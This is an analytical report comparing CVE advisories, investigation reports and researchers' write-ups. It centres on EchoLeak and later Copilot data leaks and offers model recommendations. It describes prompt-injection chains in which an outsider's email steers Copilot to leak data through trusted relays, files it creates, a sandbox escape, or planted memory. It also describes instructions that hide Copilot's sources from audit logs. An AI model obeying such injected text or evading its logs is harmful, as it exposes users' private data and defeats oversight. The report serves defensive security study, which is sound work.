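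Public evidence about who controlled the allow-list is limited. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* reports that Copilot's lists differed between the Microsoft sites hosting it, and included test systems and entries containing what looked like employees' usernames. Rehberger concluded that nobody was controlling the lists tightly. He observed this from October 2025 onwards, after EchoLeak, but the list in Ravia's article shows similar signs. Several of its server names mark test or pre-production systems, and 14 of its 29 entries appear twice. The repeats could have come from merging two teams' lists, although Aim may have introduced them in copying. None of this identifies an owner, though the list may have had one.

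### What "no customers affected" rests on

Microsoft's assurance depends on what its logs could show. Its standard audit service automatically records customers' Copilot interactions, but an investigator should not assume that this record is complete. In July 2025, Korman found a fault: if a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, the audit log did not show that Copilot had used the file. Aim's email contained a similar instruction to Copilot not to mention its source.

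The resemblance may be only partial, because Korman's account concerns files, and it is unknown whether a suppressed reference to an email would also have disappeared from the log. He also ran his tests after EchoLeak was repaired, but he says that Bargury had found and disclosed the same gap a year earlier, which would mean that it existed while EchoLeak was open. Microsoft fixed the gap in August 2025 without telling customers, and declined to issue a CVE because it had rated the flaw "important" and not "critical". Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) repeated the test after this fix and found the files in the log.

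Microsoft may have relied on better evidence than its customers' audit logs, such as a record of the Teams service's outgoing requests. An investigator would ask whether Microsoft kept such a record and how far back it went. If the record covered only the months after Aim's report, Microsoft could not use it to rule out an attack in 2024.

### Could a customer have prevented it?

Both answers to this question come from Aim. Ravia said that no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, based on what Aim knew of Copilot's settings. The claim about the default configuration comes from Gruss's remark to Cybersecurity Dive. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* used that claim as its headline, but Gruss was the only source it had for the claim.

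Aim's FAQ has almost the same questions and answers as the end of Ravia's article, but differs significantly in one place. In the FAQ, Aim blames the default configuration and adds that organisations can use data loss prevention (DLP) tags, which restrict how software handles sensitive content, or configure Copilot to ignore external email. One text is evidently a revision of the other, but Aim has not explained the change.

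Microsoft's notices to administrators mostly support Ravia. The rule that keeps external email out of Copilot did not reach public preview until July 2026. On 5 June 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced another rule, which stops Copilot from processing emails with a sensitivity label. Its preview began that month, after Microsoft had repaired EchoLeak, and a stranger's email would not normally carry the victim's label. The FAQ does not name the setting it refers to, so an older one may have existed, but there is no public evidence of it.

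Labels on sensitive files would only have reduced the loss. So the default configuration exposed organisations, but the headline wrongly implies that a careful administrator could have removed the vulnerability. An investigator could settle this by asking Microsoft for a dated list of Copilot's settings and, if the old version still exists, testing Aim's email against each setting.

### Model recommendations

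The six recommendations below illustrate what an investigation might propose. No investigator has issued them, and Microsoft may already have carried out some without saying so. The third column labels the evidence for each finding.

| Addressee | Recommendation | Finding | Test of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot's product team | Stop answers from automatically contacting any address that the model wrote | The browser loaded an image from such an address (stated by Aim) | Testers who may write the model's answer themselves cannot make it contact their server, in any app that hosts Copilot |
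| Microsoft 365's security leadership | Give the allow-list one owner, and review what each approved service does with outside addresses | The list admitted a Teams service that fetched them (stated by Aim, with support from a Microsoft employee); its owner is unknown | Every live entry has a named owner, a reason and a review less than a year old |
| Microsoft Security Response Center | Send each confirmed AI data leak to all Microsoft teams with similar products, and keep the attack as a permanent test | Similar leaks occurred in several Microsoft products in 2023 and 2024 (stated by Rehberger; Microsoft confirms one image report); how widely the company shared the lessons is unknown | Every past attack, with variants in other notations, runs against each new Copilot release |
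| Microsoft Security Response Center | Before closing a report as low severity, check whether the technique could complete a longer attack | The center closed the first 2024 report in a day (stated by Rehberger) | An outside reviewer rates a sample of closed reports again, and Microsoft publishes how many it reopened |
| Microsoft's incident response team | Publish which logs it searched for EchoLeak, for what period, and how customers can search their own | Microsoft says no customers were affected (stated by Microsoft); the search behind this is unknown | Following the published method, a customer can find the traces of a harmless simulated attack |
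| Organisations that use Copilot | Decide which accounts should let Copilot read external email | No setting known to have been available in early 2025 could keep it out (stated by Aim, consistent with Microsoft's notices) | Each group of accounts has a recorded decision, and a test email from outside stays out of Copilot's answers where the block applies |

In the test for the first recommendation, the testers write the answer themselves because Microsoft already expects some injections to succeed. A test that began with an email would also measure the classifier, and a good result might only mean that the testers had not found wording that gets past it. The recommendation covers only the zero-click attack, not links that a user clicks.

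The fifth could help an attacker learn which traces to avoid. Microsoft could reduce that risk by giving the search method to administrators and publishing only the types of log and the dates.

Office 365 IT Pros has already shown that the test for the last recommendation is simple. With the block on, Copilot could not find a distinctive message from Google that was still in the inbox. But the block treats every domain outside the customer's own Microsoft 365 account as external, even that of a sister company with a formally linked account. If a corporate group turned it on for everyone, Copilot's answers would leave out some of the group's internal email.

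## Which lessons does each form keep or lose?

The table lists eleven lessons from EchoLeak and shows how much of each a reader would learn from each document alone. "Kept" means that the document contains the lesson, "reduced" that it contains part of it, and "lost" that it omits it. The last column covers Aim's account of the attack, which is neither an advisory nor an investigation report.

| Lesson | Security advisory and CVE record | Safety investigation report | Ravia's write-up |
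|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot had a flaw that could give data to an outsider | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Microsoft has fixed it and customers need not act | Kept | Kept | Reduced |
| How severe it was compared with other flaws | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Who found it | Reduced | Kept | Reduced |
| An outsider's email and private data met in the model's input | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Several safeguards failed in series | Lost | Kept | Kept |
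| Why Microsoft built the safeguards that way | Lost | Kept, with Microsoft's help | Lost |
| The first fix was incomplete | Lost | Kept, with Microsoft's help | Lost |
| Microsoft had repaired similar leaks before | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| Other products share the design | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| What the assurance that no customer was affected rests on | Lost | Kept, with Microsoft's help | Lost |

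The comparison is biased toward the investigation report, because the advisory is a real document and nobody has written the report. In the Exchange Online case, the Cyber Safety Review Board had Microsoft's cooperation and still could not establish how the hackers got the signing key. A real report on EchoLeak might have had similar gaps, most likely in the three rows that depend on Microsoft's files.

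The advisory loses some lessons to its format, since a CVE record has no field for an incomplete first fix or for earlier leaks in related products. Microsoft chose to leave out others, although the record has room for a fuller description, as Apache's Log4j record showed. If Microsoft had added one sentence saying that text in an outsider's email could make Copilot send out private data, the advisory would have kept the fifth lesson in the table.

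### Three readers

A Copilot administrator who opened the advisory on 11 June 2025 could deal with it in a few minutes because there was nothing to install, but could not check whether the company had lost data.

An investigation report could supply a method for doing so. It would also give the administrator a reason to consider Microsoft's new block on outside email for the accounts most at risk. But a report that took a year would have appeared in about June 2026. The Cyber Safety Review Board asked cloud providers to keep logs for at least six months by default, and a company that kept them only that long would no longer have had the relevant logs to search.

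An engineer building a similar assistant at another company would learn almost nothing from the advisory except that a rival's product had an injection flaw. The investigation report would suggest specific tests. The engineer could check whether the link filter and the chat page parse an answer in the same way, and whether any approved server fetches outside addresses on request. Microsoft's trouble with its April fix would be a reason to try variants of an attack before declaring the flaw fixed. Microsoft's reasons for its decisions would also help, because the engineer's company may have a preview service that looks as harmless as the Teams one did.

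The advisory would give a regulator, such as a data protection authority, the vendor's public confirmation that the flaw existed and was critical, which is enough to open a file and send Microsoft questions. The regulator would learn from the investigation report whether Microsoft's search for victims was adequate, and could turn some of the recommendations into requirements. But safety investigators do not assign blame, so a regulator considering a penalty would have to gather its own evidence. The regulator would also need brief, comparable records of many flaws, rather than one report, to judge whether Copilot leaks data more often than competing assistants.

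### Speed and scale

Those records also spread quickly. According to the timestamps in GCVE's copy, Microsoft published the EchoLeak record at 13:22 UTC on 11 June 2025. CISA had added its labels by 13:44, and the NVD had its own entry at 14:15. Those 53 minutes cover only distribution, since Microsoft had already known about the flaw for about five months, but no investigation agency distributes its findings in under an hour.

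The shared identifier links information about the same vulnerability from organisations that have never been in contact. For example, the software company Red Hat has a machine-readable notice on CVE-2025-32711 with the status "known not affected". A program that checks a customer's Red Hat systems can therefore rule out EchoLeak without anyone needing to read about it.

Researchers also depend on this uniformity. *A Survey on Vulnerability Prioritization* (2025) reviewed 82 studies of how to decide which flaws to fix first, and 70 of them used standard databases such as CVE and the NVD. The survey also describes these databases as inconsistent, incomplete and slow to update. Accident reports are much harder to use this way because someone has to read each one and classify its findings before counting them.

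### How complete are the records?

In *Domain-constrained Synthesis of Inconsistent Key Aspects in Textual Vulnerability Descriptions*, Han, Pan and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check vulnerability descriptions from 1999 to 2023 for five facts: the type of flaw, the route of attack, the kind of attacker, the root cause and the impact. The root cause was missing from 59 per cent of the CVE descriptions. When they combined CVE with three other databases, this fell to 23 per cent. The difference is large, though the exact rates depend on how well the model recognised each fact.

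By this standard, Microsoft's sentence on EchoLeak is better than it looks, because it covers every fact except the root cause. Combining databases would not have supplied the root cause, since the NVD's entry repeats Microsoft's sentence, with a Spanish translation.

Many records also lack a credit for the finder. In *Never Emitted*, Syed (2026) examined all 4,889 valid CVE records that the NVD listed as published between 1 June and 14 August 2026, and found credits in 46.9 per cent of them. Most organisations that write CVE records either always fill in this field or never do. WPScan, which covers flaws in the WordPress publishing software, credited someone in all 342 of its records. Microsoft credited nobody in any of its 438, so the missing credit in the EchoLeak record seems to reflect Microsoft's usual practice.

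It may not be deliberate. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, displays credits on its advisory pages but left them out of all 238 matching CVE records that Syed checked. Syed points out that the credits would be missing whether GitHub had decided to withhold them or nobody had extended the software to export that field. Microsoft also displays credits on its advisory pages, so the same explanation could apply there.

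Filling in the credits field would have helped only some readers, because the NVD's format has no place for credits. Syed traced 43 credited records into the NVD and found none of the names there. The CVE format also has a field for how a flaw was discovered, which Microsoft's EchoLeak record leaves out. That field might have clarified the role of Arantes, the Microsoft employee named beside Aim on the advisory page.

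### How consistent are the scores?

The ratings most open to dispute in EchoLeak are scope and user interaction, and experienced scorers disagree about both. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use CVSS, most of them at work, and asked each to rate four flaws. They tested scope on five flaws, and for each one about 60 per cent of participants chose "unchanged" and 40 per cent "changed". One participant wrote that asking ten people about scope gets you "10 coin tosses". On a scale where 1 is full agreement, agreement on scope was below 0.1 for all five flaws.

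The closest case to EchoLeak on user interaction was a flaw that lets an attacker store malicious code on a web page, where it runs when someone visits. Only 58 per cent of participants said that this flaw required user interaction, although FIRST's published examples count the visit as interaction. Those examples support the stricter reading of EchoLeak, in which the victim's question to Copilot would also count.

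Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68 per cent of them changed at least one severity level. Participants made these judgements individually, but they reported that an average of ten people take part in an assessment at work, and 55 per cent said that colleagues always or often review their scores. Published scores may well therefore be more consistent than those in the survey.

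Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, studied published scores using 191,009 CVE entries up to January 2025. The NVD and the organisation that issued the record had both scored 44,180 of the flaws. For 194 of the 266 issuing organisations (73 per cent), the median flaw had at least one of its eight ratings in dispute, compared with two for EchoLeak.

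They also compared Microsoft's scores with one another. Microsoft had given the flaws in each of 159 groups the same description, weakness class and product, but its ratings differed within 75 of those groups. The NVD's ratings differed within 62. The scores may still be correct, because Microsoft writes its descriptions to a pattern, and two flaws that differ in important ways can end up with the same sentence. The fault then lies in the description, which doesn't show a reader why the scores differ.

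Zhang and colleagues then asked the NVD, six issuing organisations and seven other experts about the causes. Some disagreements are legitimate, for example when one company ships the same software with safer settings. But in their twelve worked examples, the most common causes were descriptions with too little detail and information the NVD did not have, with five cases each. NVD analysts also said they may assume the worst when key information is missing. They did not do so for EchoLeak, where the NVD's score was the lower of the two.

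In the latest figures, which use a broader measure, the share of organisations with a typical disagreement fell from 48 per cent to 16 per cent in the period from February 2025 to March 2026. Longer descriptions may have helped. But the measure counts a missing NVD score as agreement, so some of the fall could have come from the NVD scoring fewer flaws.

Programs that predict ratings from descriptions spread such inconsistencies. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt one, its accuracy on user interaction dropped by about 40 per cent for flaws scored by the security company Wordfence, because it had learned a different scorer's habits.

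CVSS is therefore a reasonable tool for sorting thousands of flaws into rough groups, and 80 per cent of the participants in Wunder and colleagues' survey found it useful. But it is a poor basis for arguing about a single flaw. The 1.8-point gap between Microsoft's and the NVD's scores for EchoLeak reflects how the two organisations read the definitions more than it reflects the danger to customers.

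### What an investigation loses

Safety investigations also have weaknesses, most obviously delay. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The final report came more than 17 months later, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Investigators can warn people sooner when the danger is plain. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations within six weeks, and the transport secretary acted on them immediately. The full explanation took about ten more months.

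Investigating in depth also takes a lot of work. For the Washington collision alone, the NTSB held a hearing that lasted 33 hours over three days, besides its work on the wreckage and flight recorders. No agency can do this for every event. The NTSB adopted 1,436 reports in 2025, but its board members voted on only 18, and staff issued the rest under delegated authority. Of the 1,357 aviation reports, six led to new recommendations.

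Britain's air accident investigators, the AAIB, received 783 notifications that year and opened one formal investigation and 23 field investigations. The CVE records in Syed's census appeared at about 65 a day. An agency with the AAIB's resources would have to ignore nearly all of them, and a near miss with no known victim might not be among the few it investigated.

Investigation reports also have no common scale of severity. The NTSB marks some recommendations as urgent (14 of 131 in 2025), but it has no score for ranking a faulty door panel against a leaking gas pipe. A security team that received a hundred such reports would have to read them all to decide where to start.

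Hindsight is harder to correct. An investigator should be slow to conclude that an ordinary reviewer ought to have noticed the risk in the Teams entry on Copilot's allow-list, even though it looks obvious now. Aim's researchers were searching that list for such a weakness, and Ravia writes that it took "tedious digging" through the services to find the first usable one, in SharePoint.

Investigators' findings also depend on their idea of what an accident is, or as researchers put it, what you look for is what you find. After the Comair crash, the NTSB put more weight on the crew's error than Nelson did. In the Alaska Airlines case, the NTSB found that four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, and gave Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight as part of the probable cause. An investigator who stopped at the first human error would have named whoever left out the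 bolts instead.

The same would happen with EchoLeak. An investigator who thinks of accidents as failed barriers would focus on the classifier and the link filter, and might recommend better ones. An investigator trained in CAST would ask who was responsible for the allow-list and what they believed about it. Both could be right about the facts and still give Microsoft quite different recommendations.

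### How often do organisations adopt the recommendations?

An investigation prevents the next accident only if someone acts on it, and investigators usually cannot force anyone to. The NTSB reports that organisations have carried out the recommended action in 82 per cent of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed since 1967. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* shows that the rate changed very little between 1988, when it was 80.5 per cent, and 2008, when it was 82.2 per cent. The figures may be this steady because they are running totals, which would hide a bad year.

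The 82 per cent also leaves out recommendations that are still open. At the end of 2025, the NTSB considered the response unacceptable for 197 open recommendations to the US transport department's agencies and the Coast Guard, including 60 to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air*, a journalistic analysis of recommendations since 2000, found that nearly a quarter of those made to the FAA had either ended in unacceptable action or been replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash.

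The number of closed safety recommendations can overstate how many problems were fixed. In Britain, according to the AAIB's *What is a Safety Recommendation*, investigators close a recommendation as "not adequate" if the organisation plans no action.

Even successful recommendations usually take several years to close, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. It gives the example of a seaplane that crashed in September 2022, killing all ten people on board. A small locking ring was missing from the tail controls. The ring was cheap, and the manufacturer willingly rewrote its manual so that mechanics must replace the ring whenever they take the part apart. Even so, the NTSB did not close the recommendation until April 2026.

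The investigation of the Washington collision produced 75 findings and 50 recommendations. Six months after the final report, Homendy (2026) complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that many of the serious safety gaps were no closer to a solution, although she credited Congress with significant steps.

But adoption rates don't count changes that organisations make before anyone issues a recommendation. The NTSB counted 356 such "safety actions" in 2025, nearly three times the number of new recommendations. After a tram derailed in Massachusetts, investigators could not tell why the driver had failed to operate it safely, because the tram had no cameras. They explained the benefits of cameras to the transit authority, which began fitting them to all its trams. If an investigator had asked Microsoft who owned the allow-list, that question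 alone might have prompted a change.

An investigation of Copilot might not reach 82 per cent, because many transport recommendations go to a regulator that can make them compulsory for a whole industry, while the model recommendations for EchoLeak are addressed to a private company and its customers. Unlike an aircraft maker, though, Microsoft can change Copilot for everyone by updating its own servers.

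### The finder's write-up as a third form

Aim's account fills most of the technical gap. The CVE record lists a single flaw, but Ravia counts three distinct vulnerabilities in the main chain and mentions others that Aim found along the way. Of the three readers, the engineer gains most from the account, because they can work out from Aim's description of the bypasses nearly every test that an investigation report would suggest. An attacker can read the same description, a risk that Microsoft's one sentence avoids.

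The article even describes some safeguards that held, which a story about failure can easily leave out. Aim's first attempts to use SharePoint failed because Microsoft no longer lets developers run their own code on its SharePoint servers. Other routes were blocked because the browser doesn't follow redirects or run code when loading an image. An engineer could copy these restrictions.

But Aim had to study Copilot from the outside. In one experiment, its researchers made small changes to a text and used an OpenAI encoding model to measure how far the text moved in the abstract space that retrieval systems search. The altered text was less similar to the original than two unrelated subjects were to each other. This suggested a way to spread one message across many topics, but the researchers could not use it on Copilot because they did not know which encoder Microsoft had chosen. They used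 the long email with many headings instead.

The evidence that other products share the weakness is similarly limited. Ravia argues from the design that any application built on a language model might be vulnerable if it accepts untrusted input. This is plausible, and Rehberger's earlier work on other products supports it, but the article reports no test of any assistant except Copilot.

A company article need not go through the outside comment that Annex 13 requires, which would probably have changed some of Ravia's wording. Ravia concludes that the attack achieves "complete compromise" of Copilot's data integrity, although nearly all of the article is about stealing data, not altering it. A company can also change or move its article. Ravia's is now on the site of Cato Networks, whose AI laboratory used to be Aim's research department, but the CVE record still links to Aim's old address.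 Databases log changes to a CVE record, but readers have no such history for the two versions of Aim's advice to administrators.

Aim could not see Microsoft's design reviews, the April fix or the logs behind the company's assurance that no customers were affected. An administrator who reads both the advisory and the article can learn how the attack worked but not whether anyone else used it before Aim found it.

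## Did similar leaks recur after the advisory?

During 2026, Microsoft or outside researchers made public at least nine more flaws that could let an outsider take data from a Copilot product. The team that found EchoLeak also found three of these flaws, known together as ReLeak, which worked much like EchoLeak.

The table includes EchoLeak for comparison and counts only clicks on something the attacker sent, so the victim of a zero-click attack may still have had to ask Copilot a question. A dash marks a detail missing from the accounts discussed below.

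| Date | Leak | Product | Clicks | Way out for the data | CVE | Microsoft's score | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 0 | Image, through Teams | CVE-2025-32711 | 9.3 | None |
| January 2026 | Reprompt | Copilot Personal | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| 7 May 2026 | Unnamed | Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat | 0 | – | CVE-2026-26129 | 7.5 | None |
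| 7 May 2026 | Unnamed | Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat | 0 | – | CVE-2026-26164 | 7.5 | None |
| 7 May 2026 | Unnamed | Copilot Chat in the Edge browser | 0 | – | CVE-2026-33111 | 7.5 | None |
| 4 June 2026 | SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | 1 | Through Bing | CVE-2026-42824 | 6.5 | None |
| 18 August 2026 | CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | 1 | – | CVE-2026-24301 | 8.8 | None |
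| 3 December 2026 | ReLeak, first route | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 0 | Image, through Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | Not yet public | None |
| 3 December 2026 | ReLeak, second route | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 0 | Link in a file Copilot created | CVE-2026-124132 | Not yet public | None |
| 3 December 2026 | ReLeak, third route | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 0 | Code run by Copilot | CVE-2026-78501 | 8.6 | None |

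### Three one-click leaks

The security company Varonis reported Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch, each of which needed the victim to click a link. Reprompt worked against Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. According to the technology site The Next Web, Varonis reported it in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. SearchLeak then used the same one-click technique on the business product, whose additional safeguards did not stop it. This suggests that what one product team learned did not reach another, although Microsoft may have been working on both repairs at once if Varonis had already reported SearchLeak by January.

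The link used in SearchLeak led to a genuine Microsoft address, so ordinary filters against fraudulent links were unlikely to flag it (The Hacker News, *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails*, 2026). The data at risk included emails, meeting details and one-time login codes, according to Varonis's own account (Taler, *SearchLeak*, 2026). *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a chain of three bugs, but Microsoft's SearchLeak advisory, like its EchoLeak advisory, has one sentence of description and one score.

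The Hacker News reported scores of 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the NVD, while The Next Web found 6.5 and identical ratings in both places. The two scores differ only in the rating for user interaction. Counting the click as user interaction lowers the score from 7.5 to 6.5, and a strict reading would have lowered the NVD's score for EchoLeak in the same way.

The NVD may have changed its rating between the two articles, or a reporter may have made a mistake. This case shows that Microsoft counts a click on the attacker's link as user interaction, but Microsoft did not count the EchoLeak victim's question to Copilot.

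CoSnitch also affected Copilot Personal, and its effects could outlast the conversation. The United Nations University explains that when a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page, hidden text on the page could write the attacker's instructions into Copilot's memory of that user. The instructions survived a change of password or device, and the user could reliably remove them only by reviewing and resetting the memory by hand. Microsoft's notice on CoSnitch says that resolving the flaw requires no action from customers. That is correct for the flaw itself, but instructions planted before the repair might still be in memory. Sri Lanka CERT's government alert, *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*, advises users to check Copilot's memory for suspicious entries. Microsoft's notice omits this advice, which matters little if nobody exploited the flaw,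 and Microsoft lists it as not exploited.

UNU dates Varonis's report to December 2025 and the patch to 18 August 2026, so the repair took about eight months, roughly twice as long as EchoLeak's repair.

### Three flaws with the same ratings

Much less is public about the three flaws of 7 May 2026. Microsoft's notices do not describe how an attack would begin or how the data would leave, so the flaws may or may not resemble EchoLeak. All three have the CVSS vector that the NVD had given EchoLeak, with no user interaction, unchanged scope and a score of 7.5. But Microsoft put each flaw in a different weakness class, so a search for any one class would miss at least two of them. MITRE's *Copilot Chat (Microsoft Edge) Information Disclosure Vulnerability* lists command injection, the class Microsoft first chose for EchoLeak. One of the other two flaws is in the broader injection class to which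 Microsoft later moved EchoLeak.

Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* credits only Arantes, the employee Microsoft also credited for EchoLeak. Its notice on CVE-2026-26164 credits both Arantes and an outside researcher called 0xSombra. So at least one Microsoft employee was still looking for and finding Copilot leaks a year after EchoLeak, in one case apparently before any outsider did. We would expect a company that had learned from EchoLeak to keep looking for leaks, and doing so would increase the number of CVEs.

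The table also omits at least four other records of Copilot information leaks that Microsoft published between January and May 2026. In GCVE's copy, one of these has the same description as EchoLeak apart from a capital letter, but the affected products include the Android app, and CISA judged that an attacker could not automate the attack. A reader counting recurrences cannot tell from these records whether that flaw was closely related to EchoLeak or was only described in the same words.

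### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim's researchers became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich published the group's three new attack chains on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Antipov's *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even need to open the email", 2026) and Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026) both describe the work in detail and agree on the main facts. Both rely on Cato, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, but Microsoft did repair all three flaws.

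Like EchoLeak, each of the three chains started with an outsider's unread email, which Copilot fetched when the user asked an ordinary work question. Microsoft's injection defences stopped none of them. The chains differed in how they sent the data out.

The first used an image, as EchoLeak did, but relied on Microsoft's search engine Bing instead of the Teams preview service. Bing fetched the image from the attacker's server and sent the data in the request.

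In the second, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link that carried the data. Microsoft's servers process new files in OneDrive and SharePoint in the background, and they contacted the link's address when they processed this one. In Cato's tests this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file, so closing the chat would not have stopped it. Because the request came from Microsoft's servers and not the employee's browser, the browser's allow-list offered no protection, and the company's network logs would probably have shown nothing unusual.

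The third used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python programs that the model writes, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. The programs run in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the system, and Microsoft promises in its documentation that no network traffic can enter or leave it. Cato's researchers broke that isolation and sent the data straight to an outside server. This was a failure of what Microsoft calls a deterministic defence, one that should hold whatever the model does. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

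Microsoft rated the third flaw critical and raised its score from 7.4 to 8.6. Antipov does not explain the change. Microsoft may have changed the user interaction rating from "required" to "none" while keeping scope as "changed" and confidentiality loss as "high", though other combinations of ratings would also fit the two scores. If Microsoft made that change, it first counted the victim's question to Copilot as user interaction and then decided not to. The same doubt about whether to count the victim's question applies to EchoLeak's score.

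Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Neither article lists the date of each report, so the repair times can only be given as ranges.

| Route | Repaired | Days from report to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter | 17 September | 28 to 50 |
| Files Copilot created | 11 November | 83 to 105 |
| Image through Bing | 15 November | 87 to 109 |

Microsoft patched the Bing route, the one most like EchoLeak, last. The fix took about three months, slightly less than the roughly four that EchoLeak needed. But Microsoft had by then dealt with images, relays and Copilot several times, so novelty is a weak excuse for the delay.

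Cato knows of no affected customers and no real attacks. Faisal's subheading attributes the statement about customers to Microsoft, but the article's text attributes it to Cato, which cannot see Copilot's traffic. Faisal also quotes the team's verdict that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells protection for AI systems and would be unlikely to say the problem was under control, so the verdict needs checking against the leaks that actually recurred.

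### What came back

The clearest repetition was the use of a Microsoft service that Copilot's page trusted to relay the data out. EchoLeak used Teams, while SearchLeak and the first ReLeak route used Bing. The SearchLeak route went through a domain on the copy of the allow-list that Aim had published in June 2025, a year before SearchLeak became public.

The second use of Bing is harder to excuse than the first. On 4 June 2026 Microsoft said it had fully mitigated SearchLeak. Within 11 weeks Cato had reported another attack that took data out through Bing. Microsoft's statement may still have been true. SearchLeak was a chain of three bugs, and Microsoft could have stopped it by fixing either of the two that didn't involve Bing. Or it may have fixed one Bing service while Cato found another, since Antipov calls the two channels similar but not identical. In either case, Microsoft had fixed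 the reported attack but left open the class of attacks that use a trusted Microsoft service as a relay.

How many attacks a class covers depends on the fix. The next table shows which of four possible fixes would stop each attack whose exfiltration route is known. The answers are inferences from the published descriptions, and nobody has tested them.

| Fix | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | ReLeak: Bing | ReLeak: files | ReLeak: code |
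|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the Teams service off the allow-list | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Stop answers from automatically contacting any address the model wrote | Yes | Probably | Yes | No | No |
| Check every transfer out of Copilot against who may read its sources | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if background processing counts | Yes, if the check covers running code |
| Keep outside email away from Copilot | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

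The second row is the first of the model recommendations for EchoLeak. It would have closed the Bing route but not the other two ReLeak routes, which did not pass through an answer. An investigator who wrote it in 2025 would have made it too narrow by covering only the part of Copilot that had failed. A better version would cover anything Copilot produces, including files and programs, and anything Microsoft's servers later do with that output.

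The last row lists the broadest and crudest measure, Microsoft's rule for hiding outside email from Copilot. It reached public preview in July 2026, while the three ReLeak flaws were open. A customer who had switched it on may have been protected from all three, but Copilot's answers would have left out email from clients and suppliers. The rule would not have stopped SearchLeak, because that attack started from a link.

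Willison defines the class even more broadly, as any system that combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. By that definition, Microsoft has never fixed the class and could not do so without removing much of what customers pay for.

### Does recurrence mean that nobody learned?

The same kind of leak might have returned for several reasons besides readers learning too little from the advisory. Even if that was the cause, it does not follow that a full investigation report would have prevented the leak.

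Copilot changed between the two attacks. Antipov writes that its new ability to act as an agent had increased the number of possible channels for a leak. If the second and third ReLeak routes relied on features or weaknesses that Microsoft introduced after repairing EchoLeak in spring 2025, that repair could not have closed them. The new features do not explain the first route, since Copilot's page already loaded images and trusted Bing when Aim copied the list.

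Many more people and AI agents were also looking for vulnerabilities. Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Kim (2026), in *3 lessons from frontier AI vulnerability research*, describes a Microsoft laboratory that is scaling up the same kind of work on Windows and Linux. Other teams were studying Copilot's sandboxes. Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, reports an escape that began with a malicious document, and PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes one in a newer Copilot product.

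The effect on the totals is very large. Cisco Talos (2026) counted 973 vulnerabilities in Microsoft's monthly release for September 2026, where Sophos had counted 67 in June 2025. Months vary and the two companies may count differently, but Microsoft's software is unlikely to have become 14 times worse in 15 months. Similarly, nine Copilot leaks in a year could mean that Copilot had more flaws than before, or that it had fewer and people found a larger share of them.

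The third explanation is that nobody has solved prompt injection. Some emails will get past any classifier, so another successful injection is poor evidence that Microsoft ignored EchoLeak. But Microsoft says it designs its systems so that a successful injection does no harm. By that standard, the repeated injections are excusable, but the repeated ways of getting data out still need an explanation. None of the three explanations is very convincing for the relay through a trusted service, because it was an old feature, it was on a public list, and closing it did not require solving prompt injection.

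So Microsoft arguably had not applied one specific lesson of EchoLeak widely enough, and the same may have happened after the 2024 leak. It is less clear that a longer report would have changed this. Microsoft already had Aim's full account of the attack, its own records, and engineers who had spent months on the repair. An outside investigator would have known less than those engineers about which services could act as relays. An investigation might have added a formal recommendation to review the whole list, addressed to someone who had to respond publicly. That could have helped, but organisations often leave such recommendations open for years.

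The timing is also unfavourable. An investigation that began when EchoLeak became public and met ICAO's twelve-month target would have reported in about June 2026. By then Microsoft had repaired Reprompt, the three May flaws and SearchLeak, and had known about CoSnitch for half a year. Only ReLeak was still to come, and Microsoft would have had less than two months to act on the findings before Cato began reporting it on 29 July. An urgent interim recommendation in the summer of 2025 would have had a much better chance of helping. It could have been a single sentence recommending a check of what every approved service does with an outside address.

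### Evidence that would settle it

The most useful evidence would be the date each weakness entered the product. If the Bing relay was already there in January 2025, Microsoft missed it while repairing EchoLeak. If a developer added it later, the fault lies in how the company reviews changes, and a better repair in 2025 would not have prevented it.

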